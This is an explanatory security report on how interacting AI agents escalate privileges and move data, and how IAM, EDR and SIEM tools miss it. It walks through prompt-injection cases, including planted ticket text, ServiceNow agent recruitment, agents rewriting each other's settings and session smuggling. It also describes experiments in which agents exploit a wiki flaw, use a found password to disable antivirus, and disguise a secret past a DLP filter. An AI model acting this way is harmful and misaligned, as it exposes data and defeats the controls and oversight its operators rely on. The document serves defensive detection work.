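# Detecting privilege escalation and unusual data movement by interacting AI agents inside an organisation

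## How AI agents in an organisation get access and pass work to one another

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to decide which steps a task needs and then carries them out, such as looking up records, running programs or sending messages. Companies run agents in customer support, human resources, IT and engineering, often several at once, and the agents pass work to one another. Agents need access to the organisation's systems to do this, so somebody has to give each one an account, a token or a key. Security teams have decades of practice in managing accounts for staff and ordinary programs, but agents fit neither pattern well because they choose their steps as they go. A group of agents can move data from a customer database to an outside mailbox even though every system along the way checked the request and correctly allowed it under its own rules.

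To detect that kind of event, a security team has to know whose permissions an agent is using at each step and how to judge whether a step is excessive, both of which are less obvious than they sound.

### What an agent consists of

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model with a set of tools and a memory. For security purposes, an agent's credentials are a fourth part. These are the accounts, tokens and keys it can present to other systems.

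The model only reads and produces text, so it needs the software around it to do things like open a database. The software supplies a list of tools, each with a description and the inputs it takes, and the model writes a call such as "look up customer 1182". The software runs the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards institute NIST, describes the same cycle, in which the agent takes in instructions, uses them to fetch more context, processes it, perhaps acts, and returns a response. The fetching can repeat many times within one task. An agent that receives the same request twice may make different calls, unlike a nightly backup script, which makes the same calls every night.

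An agent's memory holds earlier requests, tool results and documents, and the agent retrieves whatever looks relevant to its task, so text can have an effect long after it arrives. Ji and colleagues give the example of a web search result that contains an instruction to grant location access at the next request, so the harm occurs after the search is finished.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to data sources and services. An MCP server sits between the agent and, say, a customer database. South (2025) notes in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, an OpenID Foundation whitepaper, that MCP's authorisation rules cover the link from the agent's side to that server. The server must then log in to the database separately, and organisations often rely on custom code for this second link. One request may therefore pass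 two checks, under two different credentials, before it reaches any data.

### How agents delegate

In a system with several agents, a lead agent usually takes the person's request, splits it into parts and gives each part to an agent with the right tools. The instruction is typically a message in ordinary language, such as "find the customers with overdue invoices". Some frameworks send messages from one agent to another, while others broadcast each message to every agent. Some agents can also create sub-agents during a task. The Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies warn in joint guidance that operators cannot always see the resulting chains of agents.

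A delegation chain is the sequence from the person who made a request, through each agent that passed it on, to the tool that carried it out. The tool interacts directly only with the last agent, so unless the credential carries the request's history, the tool cannot determine whether the request came from a clerk, a manager or a line of text in an email.

The obvious safeguard is to narrow permissions at each step. A clerk who may read ten records could let an agent read only those ten, and that agent could let the next one read only one record. South calls this scope attenuation and lists the lack of clear mechanisms for it as an open problem. A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, outlines how agents should prove their identity to one another, but it does not settle how one agent limits what the agents further down may do.

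### Three ways to authorise an agent

An organisation can give an agent a service account, an account that belongs to a program rather than a person. Microsoft's *What are agent identities*, part of the documentation for its Entra identity service, calls this autonomous access, in which the administrator grants rights directly to the agent's identity. It suits unattended work, such as the scheduled maintenance and network log monitoring mentioned in Microsoft's *Key concepts*. When such an agent requests a record, the database checks the request against the agent's entitlements (the permissions the agent holds), regardless of who asked the agent for the record.

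In a second arrangement, the agent uses the rights of the person making the request. When a person signs in, a login service issues a token, a piece of data that other systems accept as evidence that its holder may do certain things. The agent receives the person's token, exchanges it for one that the target system accepts, and acts within that person's permissions. If the exchanged token names only the user, the agent impersonates the user, and the log records the agent's actions as if the user had taken them. South recommends "on-behalf-of" tokens, which name both the person who delegated the authority and the agent that used it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on bad habits in identity management, describes a cruder version, in which an employee runs an agent on a local machine under the employee's own account. That agent impersonates the employee and can reach everything the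 employee can.

The quickest way to give agents access is to have them share an API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request. These keys often stay valid for months or years. NIST objects that they do not prove identity, since any person or program that has the key can use it, and that they give broad access with no finer limits. Developers also tend to leave them in configuration files and logs. If three agents share a key, the receiving system's log shows the key but not which agent made the call.

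None of these arrangements works very well for an agent that serves a whole team. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) attributes the difficulty to older identity systems, which were designed for long-lived human accounts, whereas one agent may act for many users at once. South finds no popular protocol that supports agents shared among people with different permissions. Organisations tend to give the shared agent enough access for everybody it might serve.

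An article by the security vendor Wing Security in The Hacker News describes a company that gives its marketing agent broad access to customer data. A new employee with deliberately limited permissions asks the agent to analyse why customers leave, and receives sensitive details of specific customers whose records he could not have opened himself. Wing sells a product for this problem and does not name the company, so the story illustrates the problem but is not evidence of how often it happens. Still, an agent with broader access than its users can expose data this way without any attacker. NIST plans a practice guide on the identity and authorisation of agents, but its NCCoE, the centre responsible for the concept paper, lists the project as still soliciting comments (*Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*).

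### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

John's request was honest, but an attacker can get a similar result through prompt injection, which means placing text in what an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The attacker may type the text directly into a request, or hide it in an email, web page or support ticket for an agent to read later (indirect prompt injection). This works because, in the design described above, the user's request and the content of retrieved documents reach the model as text in the same context, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email whose text induces an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

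The attacker usually wants privilege escalation, which means gaining or using access beyond what was intended. On computers with several users, security specialists distinguish vertical escalation, in which a user gains higher privileges, such as an administrator's, from horizontal escalation, in which a user gains access to the files of another user of the same rank. Both terms apply to agents with little change. A support agent escalates vertically if it acquires the right to create accounts, and horizontally if it opens the tickets of a different clerk.

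A user or program can also benefit from high privileges without holding them. The classic account is *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare offered its users a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write files there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could choose a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler held the licence, the operating system let it write to that file, and the billing information was lost.

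The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the compiler made the request. In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the user who started it and the licence from the staff, and it had no way to specify which authority to use for a given file. Hardy also notes that the code for the debugging output was correct when it was written. It became wrong when the staff added the licence. Similarly, giving one agent a new permission can make an existing chain of agents unsafe, even if nobody has changed any agent's code.

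Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file because the user did not have one. Some of the token formats South discusses for delegation between agents use the same idea.

Ji and colleagues reproduced the confused deputy problem with agents. In their demonstration, a user of AIOS-AutoGen, a framework with broadcast messages, installs a third-party web browser application that includes a search agent with a hidden instruction. Whenever the user searches, the search agent first broadcasts a request to unlock the front door, and a separate smart-lock agent, which trusts its peers, unlocks it. The search agent never had access to the lock. The researchers then showed that even a benign search agent can trigger the same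 chain if it retrieves a web page containing the instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes an office version, in which an insider outside the privileged IT group asks a patching agent to install an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it.

In a confused deputy attack, one party lacks a permission and uses another party's. In collusion, two parties combine permissions that neither could misuse alone. Ji and colleagues give an example from Android phones, where one app can read email credentials but has no internet access, a second has internet access but no credentials, and the first passes the credentials to the second. Somebody has to write both apps to do this, but a single message may be enough to make two agents combine permissions that are harmless separately. The term "collusion" therefore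 has to cover combinations that neither agent was built to make.

### Two meanings of privilege escalation

Writers on agents use "privilege escalation" in two senses, and a detector for one can be useless for the other.

In the older sense of privilege escalation, a party goes beyond its entitlements by gaining or using access that it does not hold. In the newer sense, an agent goes beyond its task by doing something the request did not require, whether or not it had permission. Ji and colleagues use the newer sense and count any action beyond the minimum that the user's intent calls for.

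An agent can easily go beyond its task without going beyond its permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate mentions a calendar bot with access to everybody's meetings. Suppose a user asks it to find a free half-hour with one colleague, and it reads the diaries of the entire company. It has permission to read them all, but the task required very few of them. An agent can also exceed its permissions while staying within its task, for example if it finds a forgotten administrator password and uses it to open a file that it needs but isn't allowed to read.

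Delegation also makes it unclear whose entitlements to count. Hardy's compiler stayed within its own entitlements but exceeded the user's. A database that checks only the agent's service account will allow a request that the person who started the chain could not have made. A stricter system could also check that person's entitlements, if it knows who the person is. Escalation beyond the task is harder to check for, because permission tables don't record what a task needs, and often nobody has written it down.

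### A worked example

The following case is invented, numbers included. Dana is a support clerk at a company with 40,000 customers. She may read the 10 customer records that belong to her open tickets. Three agents help with the work:

- The help agent takes requests from Dana and her colleagues and passes parts of them on.
- The records agent looks up customers, and its service account can read all 40,000 records.
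- The report agent writes summaries, and its service account can send mail outside the company.

Dana asks the help agent to go through her open tickets and suggest replies. One ticket comes from an attacker who posed as a customer. Below an ordinary complaint, the attacker has planted instructions for any agent that reads the ticket to find all customers with overdue payments and send a summary to an outside address. The help agent treats these instructions as part of its job.

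| Call | Credential | Why the check passes |
|---|---|---|
| The help agent opens the ticket | Dana's delegated token | Dana may read her open tickets |
| The help agent asks the records agent for every overdue customer | The help agent's account | The help agent may send requests to the records agent |
| The records agent fetches 4,000 records and returns them | The records agent's service account | The account may read all 40,000 records |
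| The help agent passes the records and the outside address to the report agent | The help agent's account | The help agent may send requests to the report agent |
| The report agent mails a summary to the address | The report agent's service account | The account may send mail outside the company |

The chain fetched 400 times as many records as Dana may read, and her task needed at most 10. No password leaked and each agent used only permissions it held, so there was no escalation relative to the agents' own entitlements. The records agent is a confused deputy because it used its broad read access to serve a request that started with a clerk and a stranger's ticket. The outcome resembles collusion, since the records agent cannot send external email and the report agent cannot open the customer database, but together they sent the data outside the organisation.

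Dana's company also has security tools of the five usual kinds, each of which covers only a part of this event:

- Identity and access management (IAM) decides who may do what, by verifying both the identity and the permissions of whoever makes a request.
- Endpoint detection and response (EDR) watches the processes and files on individual machines for signs of an attack.
- Security information and event management (SIEM) collects logs from many systems in one place and runs alert rules over them.
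- Data loss prevention (DLP) inspects outgoing content, such as mail and uploads, for sensitive material.
- User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) builds a baseline, a record of normal behaviour, for each account and flags departures from it.

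## How an agent comes to act beyond its intended scope

Dana's customer data left the company because service accounts had overly broad access and a ticket contained planted instructions. Neither fault would have done much harm alone, and many of the cases below also combine causes. Distinguishing the causes still helps because they leave different traces. An administrator can find a bad permission before anyone misuses it, whereas planted text has no effect until an agent reads it. Agents also exceed their scope without any attacker, for example when one works around a refusal in order to finish its task.

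Ji and colleagues count any action beyond the task as privilege escalation. For a request q, they write T_q for the smallest set of actions that fulfils it, where an action is a tool call or a message to another agent, including its arguments. An agent escalates as soon as it takes an action that is not in T_q. In Dana's case, T_q includes fetching the records that belong to her open tickets. Fetching the records of every overdue customer uses the same tool and the same account, but it lies outside T_q because the arguments are different.

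Ji and colleagues call T_q "oracle-defined", meaning its definition relies on an imaginary judge who knows the right actions in advance. A real security team has to infer those actions from the request.

In the same model, an attacker can reach an agent through five routes: the user's request, the result of a tool call, a document database the agent consults, a message from another agent, and a third-party agent with its own hostile instructions. The list covers attacks well but leaves out other causes of escalation. Ji and colleagues assume that agents escalate only when hostile input prompts them to, but experiments by the security company Irregular, covered later in this section, give reason to doubt that.

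### Permissions that are wrong from the start

Joint guidance published in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies describes a hypothetical organisation that uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories, and evaluates these permissions only when it deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust its actions. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, gains the agent's permissions, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert.

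The audit log records all of this, but the entries look legitimate because approving payments is the procurement agent's job. An investigator would have to notice that something is missing, such as an employee's purchase request matching the payment. The damage depends on the permissions the agent was originally granted. If it could approve payments only against an existing order and only up to a fixed sum, the attacker would have gained much less from the same compromised tool.

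Overly broad grants, such as the records agent's access to every customer, are fairly easy to recognise once somebody looks for them. Inherited roles are harder to spot because nobody assigns them to the agent directly. ServiceNow's platform runs IT help desks and similar services. According to the company's documentation, *Implement access control in AI agents*, an agent on the platform runs by default as a "dynamic user", with the roles of whoever started it. If an administrator asks such an agent to sort tickets, it therefore has the administrator's roles for the length of the task, unless its builder has limited the roles it can take over.

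ServiceNow also lets an agent run as an "AI user" with fixed roles of its own. According to the documentation, a task can then succeed even if the person who started it has lower privileges. That is often the purpose of such an agent, but it also makes a confused deputy possible. The same page explains that the access control lists for agents determine who may start an agent but do not limit what the agent does afterwards.

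Some software checks permissions only when an agent starts and then stores the result. The Australian Signals Directorate illustrates this with an agent that sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without a proper review and grants it broad access at start-up. After an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on the stored decisions and calls sensitive account functions that should need a new check for every request. The organisation also hasn't separated its agents properly, so the attacker moves on to the ones that handle billing and refunds. If an administrator had withdrawn the permission, the permission table would have looked correct while the agent kept using the stored decisions.

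Whoever finds credentials left within an agent's reach can act as somebody else. AppOmni, a company that sells security monitoring for online business software, reported an extreme case to ServiceNow on October 23, 2025. ServiceNow had shipped several connections to its agents that used the same secret for every customer and accepted an email address as proof of identity. Anyone who had the secret and knew an administrator's email address could send requests as that administrator.

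AppOmni considered the impersonation fairly harmless by itself, since an outsider could do little more than send misleading messages to support staff. It became serious because ServiceNow also shipped an agent that could create records in any table, including those holding users and their roles. AppOmni used this agent to create an administrator account. ServiceNow fixed the flaw a week after the report and removed the agent. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw in practice. Such an attack would leave entries under the real administrator's name, so the new account would probably be the easiest sign to find.

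The last common mistake is letting agents accept requests from any other agent by default. The following table lists the evidence each mistake leaves. Much of this evidence is visible in advance, so these problems are the easiest to catch.

| Mistake | What an administrator can find beforehand | What the records contain after misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Overly broad grant | Permissions that the agent has never used | Ordinary entries under the agent's own account |
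| Inherited role | A setting that runs the agent as whoever starts it | Entries under a person's name for actions that the person did not request |
| Check only at start-up | Little in the permission table, since the fault is in the software | Actions with no recent permission check before them |
| Credential within reach | Passwords and keys in files that the agent can read | A login with an account that the agent does not normally use |
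| Open to requests from all agents | Agents that can find one another without a business reason | Messages between agents whose jobs are unrelated |

### Planted text that passes from a weak agent to a strong one

Even an agent that can only read and sort tickets is unsafe if it reads text from strangers and can ask a more powerful agent for help. The weaker agent reads an attacker's text and passes the work on, so the text never has to reach the powerful agent directly. In late 2025, AppOmni published a demonstration of this in Now Assist, ServiceNow's product for AI agents, and called the technique second-order prompt injection.

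Three default settings made this possible. The language models available for Now Assist supported agent discovery, a feature that searches for another agent when the current one cannot complete a task. The platform also grouped agents that shared a chat channel into one team and marked each published agent as discoverable. AppOmni says customers often did not realise that their agents formed a team.

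For the demonstration, AppOmni set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents so that only an administrator could use them. One categorised incident tickets. The other could read, create and update records in the ticket tables. AppOmni also created a user with few privileges, who could file tickets and read their own, but not anyone else's. This user filed a ticket and wrote instructions in its description for any agent reading it to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into this one, and to find other agents if it could not do so itself. When the administrator had the ticket categorised, the first agent recruited the second, which copied the confidential text into the user's ticket. The user then opened the ticket and read the text. ServiceNow's own protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

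In other tests, AppOmni got agents to give an attacker's account the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outside address. What an attacker can achieve depends on the tools the team's agents have between them.

The Now Assist agents ran with the rights of the person who started them, not through a broad service account as in Dana's case. This is normally the more careful arrangement, but that person was an administrator and the text came from somebody else. A token naming both the user and the agent would not have helped much, because it would have correctly named the administrator, who was allowed to read both tickets.

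The attack leaves a mismatch between the task and the agents' actions. Categorising a ticket requires reading that ticket and setting a category, but here the agents also read a second ticket and rewrote the description of the first. AppOmni recommends comparing the original task with the tools the agents used, and sells a product that does so, but gives no figures for how well the comparison works. An investigator may not find the planted text, because the agents followed its instruction to replace the description that contained it. The text would survive only in an edit history or in a record of what the agents read.

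ServiceNow replied that the system worked as intended, and it updated its documentation to make the risks clearer. AppOmni's Aaron Costello, who found the problem, agreed that it "isn't a bug in the AI" (The Hacker News, 2025), so both sides treated it as a configuration problem. The attack needed both the discovery settings and tools that could run without human approval. AppOmni advises customers to require approval for tools that change records or send email, and to split agents into teams that each have only the abilities needed for one kind of task. Splitting agents up doesn't stop planted text from working, but it limits which agents the attack can use.

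ServiceNow has since tightened some of its controls. According to a post by Chen, a ServiceNow employee, anyone who builds an agent must now specify who can discover and use it. According to ServiceNow's documentation, updated on September 1, 2026, new installations refuse access to any agent without an explicit access list, but existing customers who upgrade have to opt in. These changes would not have stopped AppOmni's demonstration, because the administrator who started the first agent would have passed the checks for both agents. Limiting the roles each agent can take over might have stopped it, if the builder had set the limits tightly enough. The documentation's page on access control does not specify whether published agents can still discover one another by default.

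After AppOmni's other report, ServiceNow removed a ready-made agent with the same name as the record-management agent in this test, but customers can still build one with similar powers. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT, lists the Now Assist finding as research on a risk, not as an incident.

### Agents that can change each other's settings

In the ServiceNow case, the weaker agent asked the stronger one for help during the same task. An agent can also influence a later task by changing another agent's rules. *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, a September 2025 post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on the blog Embrace The Red, demonstrates this with two coding agents, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code.

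Developers often run several coding agents on one project, for instance to have one check another's work. These agents keep many of their settings in ordinary files. The settings determine which commands an agent may run without asking and which outside tools it can call. Other files hold standing instructions. Rehberger had shown that an agent misled by planted text could rewrite its own settings and so remove its own restrictions. Vendors then began to require the user's permission for such changes. Willison (2025) observed in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* that sensible agents could no longer freely edit their own settings.

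Copilot could still write to the settings of other agents. In Rehberger's scenario, planted text leads Copilot to add a malicious tool server to Claude Code's configuration. The attacker's code runs only when the developer next uses Claude Code, which loads the changed file. Claude Code could then loosen Copilot's settings.

This kind of escalation removes a restriction on how the agent may use the developer's entitlements, such as the need to ask before it runs a command. The entitlements themselves stay the same, so the change does not appear in any permission table. The clearest trace is one agent's process writing to another agent's settings file, which may happen well before any harm. Some of these files are in the user's home folder, where the project's version history would not record the change. An investigator who examines only the second agent would see it following its own configuration.

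Rehberger reported the demonstration to Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Microsoft did not consider it severe enough for immediate servicing but said it might look into better mitigations. The general problem remained six months later, when Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, found that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex generally declined to weaken their own security settings but would each weaken the other's. Each agent treated the other's configuration as an ordinary project file. Both products offer centrally managed settings that project files cannot override, but an administrator has to enable and configure them separately for each agent, which Kaplan warns is easy to get wrong.

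Narrowing permissions at each step of a delegation does not protect against this, because Copilot never delegates to Claude Code or sends it a message. The two agents only share a place where both can write.

### Extra instructions in a conversation between agents

A hostile agent can react to what the target agent does next, while planted text in a document cannot and so usually works in one go. In late 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attack of this kind that it calls agent session smuggling. It targets agents that communicate over A2A and remember earlier messages in the same session. When an agent sends a request to a hostile agent, the hostile agent sends back a series of extra instructions before it returns the expected answer.

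In two demonstrations by Unit 42, a user asked a financial assistant for news about the AI market, and the assistant delegated the question to a research assistant controlled by an attacker. In one, the research assistant asked a series of apparently harmless follow-up questions, and the financial assistant's answers disclosed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the other, the research assistant's extra messages led the financial assistant to buy 10 shares that the user had not asked for. The user received the news summary in both cases, and an ordinary chat window would have shown nothing else.

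The financial assistant's activity log contained extra rows in both cases. In the data theft, 17 rows of exchanges separated the request in row 10 from the final answer in row 28. In the share purchase, four rows separated the request in row 7 from the answer in row 12, and they included the call to the trading tool. The extra rows are useful evidence but not proof, since an honest research agent may also ask what the user meant. Their content matters more than their number, because answering a question about market news should not require the user's chat history or involve a purchase.

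Unit 42 attributes the problem to the trust that agents place in one another, which would affect any protocol that remembers a conversation. It found no flaw in A2A itself that a vendor could simply patch. It mainly recommends that a person confirm sensitive actions through a separate channel that the model cannot influence. It also suggests checking the remote agent's messages against the purpose of the original request, and requiring agents to present signed credentials. Signed credentials show which agent sent a message, but an attacker may have taken control of that agent.

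Unit 42 had not observed the attack in the wild when it published its report, which *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Underhill, 2025) covered on November 3. Unit 42 rates the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents. Dana's three agents all belong to her company, so this attack would become a serious concern mainly if the company connected one of them to an outside agent, such as a supplier's.

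### Agents that exceed their scope without an attacker

All the cases since the table involve an attacker who wants the agents to do something they should not. But agents sometimes pursue a legitimate goal in a way that nobody intended. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that must maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require restarts, which leaves the system less secure.

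Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* (March 2026) tests whether agents working in a company would go as far as an actual attack. Irregular, which works with AI developers to evaluate their models' hacking abilities, built a network for a fictional company, MegaCorp. The servers and applications were real, and the agents ran on publicly available models from leading AI developers, which the report does not name. None of the agents had instructions to attack anything or get around security.

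MegaCorp's research system consisted of a Lead agent, which planned the work, and an Analyst, which could run code, use the internet and log in to the company wiki as an ordinary user. The instructions stressed that tasks were important and had to succeed. The Lead's instructions also included "Do not take no for an answer!" and an order to make its sub-agents work creatively around obstacles. A user asked when the chief executive would step down and who would succeed him, and mentioned that the answer was in an upcoming shareholders' report on the wiki.

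The Analyst tried to open the report, got an "access denied" page and told the Lead that only administrators could read it. The Lead should have stopped there, but it sent increasingly insistent messages. In one, it claimed that the board was furious, although neither the request nor the instructions mentioned the board. In another, it ordered the Analyst to use every vulnerability it could find. The Analyst then found a weakness in the wiki's software, gave itself an administrator's session and returned the restricted information to the user. The messages between the two agents show this whole sequence, but the wiki's own records would show only a refusal followed by a successful visit to the same page with administrator rights.

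The second setup had a single agent, which downloaded files to a Windows backup server when employees requested them over the chat service Slack. Its instructions described the downloads as urgent and told it not to accept errors. In Irregular's scenario, an attacker with access to the company's Slack requested a file that was malware. Windows Defender antivirus blocked the download, and the agent was likely to give up at that point. In the run that Irregular describes, it instead tried to switch Defender off but lacked permission. It then found an administrator's password in an unrelated maintenance script, used it to switch Defender off and downloaded the malware.

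This run combines several of the faults in the table above. Someone had left a password where the agent could read it. Logging in with that password would be unusual for this agent, and switching off the antivirus software is also conspicuous. The agent's own account had narrow permissions, as good practice requires, but the password it found by chance let it exceed them, which is privilege escalation in the older sense.

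In the third setup, an Author agent wrote social media posts from technical documents and a Reviewer agent submitted them for publication. A DLP filter checked each post for passwords and similar secrets. A malicious user asked for a post with all the access details from a document that contained an administrator's password, and falsely claimed that management had approved it and that the company would lose money without it. The agents refused in most runs. In some, however, the Author had been told not to stop until the post was published, and it kept arguing until the Reviewer gave in. The filter then blocked the post. In most of these runs the Reviewer stopped there, but sometimes the two agents disguised the password until a version passed the filter. A record of submissions would then show several blocked posts about the same document, followed by an accepted one.

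Only the research system had no attacker. In the other two setups, a malicious person supplied the goal but did not tell the agents to disable the antivirus software or get around the filter. The agents came up with those steps after a control had stopped them. An attack and an agent's own overreach are therefore harder to separate than a list of routes suggests.

### Why the agents did not stop

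Irregular names four factors that appear to contribute to this behaviour and notes that not every case requires all of them:

- Autonomy for generic action. The agent can run any code or command, instead of choosing from a short list of specific tools. The Analyst could investigate the wiki's software only because it could run commands and use the internet.
- Sense of agency. The instructions encourage initiative, for example by calling a task urgent or telling the agent to find a way past errors. Developers write such lines because they help agents finish more tasks.
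- Environmental cues and obstacles. An error message or a notice about security can steer the agent towards looking for weaknesses. The wiki's "access denied" page, for example, invited readers to report vulnerabilities and pointed to a list of earlier ones.
- Multi-agent feedback loops. Two agents that cannot proceed keep urging each other to try something else. One agent may have instructions not to finish without success while the other keeps meeting refusals.

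These factors are plausible, and a company could check its own agents for each of them before deployment. The evidence for them consists of transcripts. Irregular reports no runs in which it removed one factor and kept the others, so the experiments do not establish how much each contributes or whether removing one would be enough. Irregular advises against relying on an instruction such as "be creative but not malicious".

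The feedback loop is specific to interacting agents, and it affects what a company should expect from its logs. The Analyst first reported the refusal correctly. A test of the Analyst alone, with a patient user, might well have ended there, and the company would have concluded that the agent respects access controls. The Analyst's behaviour changed because another agent pressured it, in messages that no employee wrote or read.

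### What a simulated company can show

The full report does not state how many runs there were in any of the three setups, or what number or share of them ended in an attack. It says that agents usually refused in the backup server and social media setups. Irregular's online summary claims that agents behaved offensively in "a meaningful fraction of runs", but the report contains no figures to support this. The summary also claims that no adversarial prompting was involved. This is true of the research system, but the other two setups depended on a malicious request.

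One run of an experiment like this is enough to show that an agent on a current commercial model, given familiar kinds of instructions, may use a password it comes across to switch off a security tool. A simulated company also lets researchers repeat the same situation safely and record every message and command, which few real companies do. For people who build detection systems, the transcripts are probably more useful than an estimate of how often this happens, because they show the order of events and which systems would have recorded them.

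Irregular's experiments don't show how often a company's own agents will act beyond their intended scope. Irregular chose the weak points, including the password in the script and the flaw in the wiki, and wrote instructions that pushed the agents hard. Real companies have such weak points and developers write such instructions, but the experiments don't measure how often the two occur together. Some agents also change their behaviour during an evaluation, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance. In a simulation, this could make the results look better or worse than they would in normal use.

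Other evidence makes it hard to dismiss the results as a product of the setup. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira) describes a study in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks working with agents that had email accounts, file systems and persistent memory in a live laboratory environment. It documents eleven cases of failure, including agents obeying people who were not their owners, disclosing sensitive information and carrying out destructive commands. The researchers were partly trying to make the agents fail, so this study also can't show how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

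Irregular also cites two cases from outside its own network. In February 2026, according to a user's post on Reddit, a coding agent met a password prompt while trying to stop a web server. It found another way to gain full control of the machine and used it without asking. In the other case, described in a document published by the AI developer Anthropic, a model collected login tokens from its surroundings, including one it knew belonged to a different user. Neither system had been told to attack anything. The later section on responding to alerts covers a far larger real case, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

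## What conventional security tools see and what they miss

On the day of the leak, all five of the usual security tools were running at Dana's company, and none raised an alarm. Together they recorded most of what happened, and a few fairly simple changes would have produced an alert. Several vendors of newer products would therefore be overstating the problem if they concluded that such tools can't detect what agents do. Finding those changes requires knowing the assumptions built into each tool about the people and programs it monitors.

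In this invented case, the leak happened on a Tuesday. The help agent opened the ticket at 10:42:03, and the report agent emailed the summary at 10:42:40. The finance team uses the same agents every Friday to send a list of all overdue customers to an outside debt collection firm. That weekly job is legitimate, but in most logs it looks almost exactly like the leak.

### IAM: the account stands in for the requester

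IAM treats an account as a stand-in for whoever wants the access, and it assumes that a fixed list of permissions captures what that party should do. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) argues that this breaks down with agents, because an agent can hold legitimate access and still fetch more than it needs or share data with an unsuitable tool. The database in Dana's case wrote this line:

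`10:42:12 account=records-agent action=read table=customers filter=overdue rows=4000 result=allowed`

Everything in the line is correct, but it doesn't include Dana or the ticket. It would not trigger any of the usual rules, because IAM alerts mostly concern refused requests, odd logins and permission changes, and this account read a table it is allowed to read.

Wing Security's article in The Hacker News concludes that, because of agents, security teams can no longer detect misuse or attribute it reliably. Wing sells visibility into agents, and its claim is too broad. Dana's name is missing because the records agent uses a service account. If the agent presented a token that named both Dana and itself, the database could compare the query with her 10 records and refuse it. IAM rules check for refusals, so they would also reveal the attempt. Such a token would not have stopped AppOmni's ServiceNow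 demonstration, in which the agents had an administrator's rights.

IAM teams also carry out access reviews, in which someone periodically checks permissions and withdraws those that nobody needs. A review might have caught the records agent's access to all 40,000 customers before the leak, but excessive access is so common that it hardly stands out. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) analysed more than 680,000 identities in cloud accounts and found that 99% of users, roles and services had more permissions than they needed. Palo Alto Networks sells tools for this problem, but even a much lower figure would leave a reviewer with an unmanageable list. Reviewers often look for permissions that an account hasn't used recently, but that test also works badly here, because over a year the records agent may well look up most customers for one clerk or another. Its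 access is excessive for any single request, though perhaps not for the account as a whole.

### EDR: the process looks normal

EDR software runs on individual machines and assumes that an attack will show up there as a strange program, file or connection. Suppose that Dana's three agents run on one of the company's servers. EDR would record something like this:

`10:42:31 host=agents-01 process=python uptime=19d connect=model-provider:443`

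The agent's process has run for 19 days, and all day it opens the same encrypted connections to the model provider, the database and the mail server. It loads no malware and starts no new programs, so it triggers none of the usual detection rules.

In *ADR*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe the same limit at Uber, where they built a detection system for the company's agents. EDR records that an agent wrote a file, but not the prompt or tool calls that led to it. Saving a configuration file and saving a stolen password can therefore look alike.

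The messages between agents are even harder to observe from outside. If the three agents are parts of one program, the request for every overdue customer passes from one to the next in the server's memory and never crosses a network. If they run on separate machines, the messages are probably encrypted in transit. If they run on a software vendor's platform, as ServiceNow's agents do, the organisation has no machine there on which to install EDR.

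EDR is much more useful when an agent runs commands directly on a machine. In Irregular's backup server experiment, an agent tried to switch off the antivirus software, which is the kind of attempt EDR is designed to report. Vendors are also extending these products. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), Microsoft Defender for Endpoint now identifies local agents by their running processes and counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent. This helps a company find out which agents it has. Ordinary software inventories are less useful for this because they miss agents without an installer and don't show whether anyone uses an installed tool.

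For EDR to flag Dana's case, the company would have to combine the process record with the agents' own record of prompts and tool calls. Uber's system does this for coding agents on employees' laptops by reading the agents' session files. A rule can then flag a session in which the user asked for a ticket summary and the agent read login keys and contacted a website. The system collects data once an hour, which is fine for an investigation but slow for Dana's chain, which took 37 seconds.

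### SIEM: five harmless events

A SIEM can only match logged events against rules written in advance. If every system in Dana's case sends its logs, the SIEM receives five entries, one for each call in the first section's table, under four identities. Typical rules flag repeated failed logins, new administrator accounts or disabled logging. None of the five entries matches these rules, because each is valid on its own.

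The security team could add a rule that combines two of them:

- an agent reads more than 500 customer records, and
- within ten minutes, an agent sends mail to an outside address.

This rule would have fired on Tuesday at 10:42:40. It would also fire every Friday, when finance sends its list to the debt collectors. The team could exempt Fridays, but then the rule would miss any attack on a Friday. A better version would check who made the original request and why, which requires every system to log the same task number. Most systems don't do this by default, and the next section explains how to set it up.

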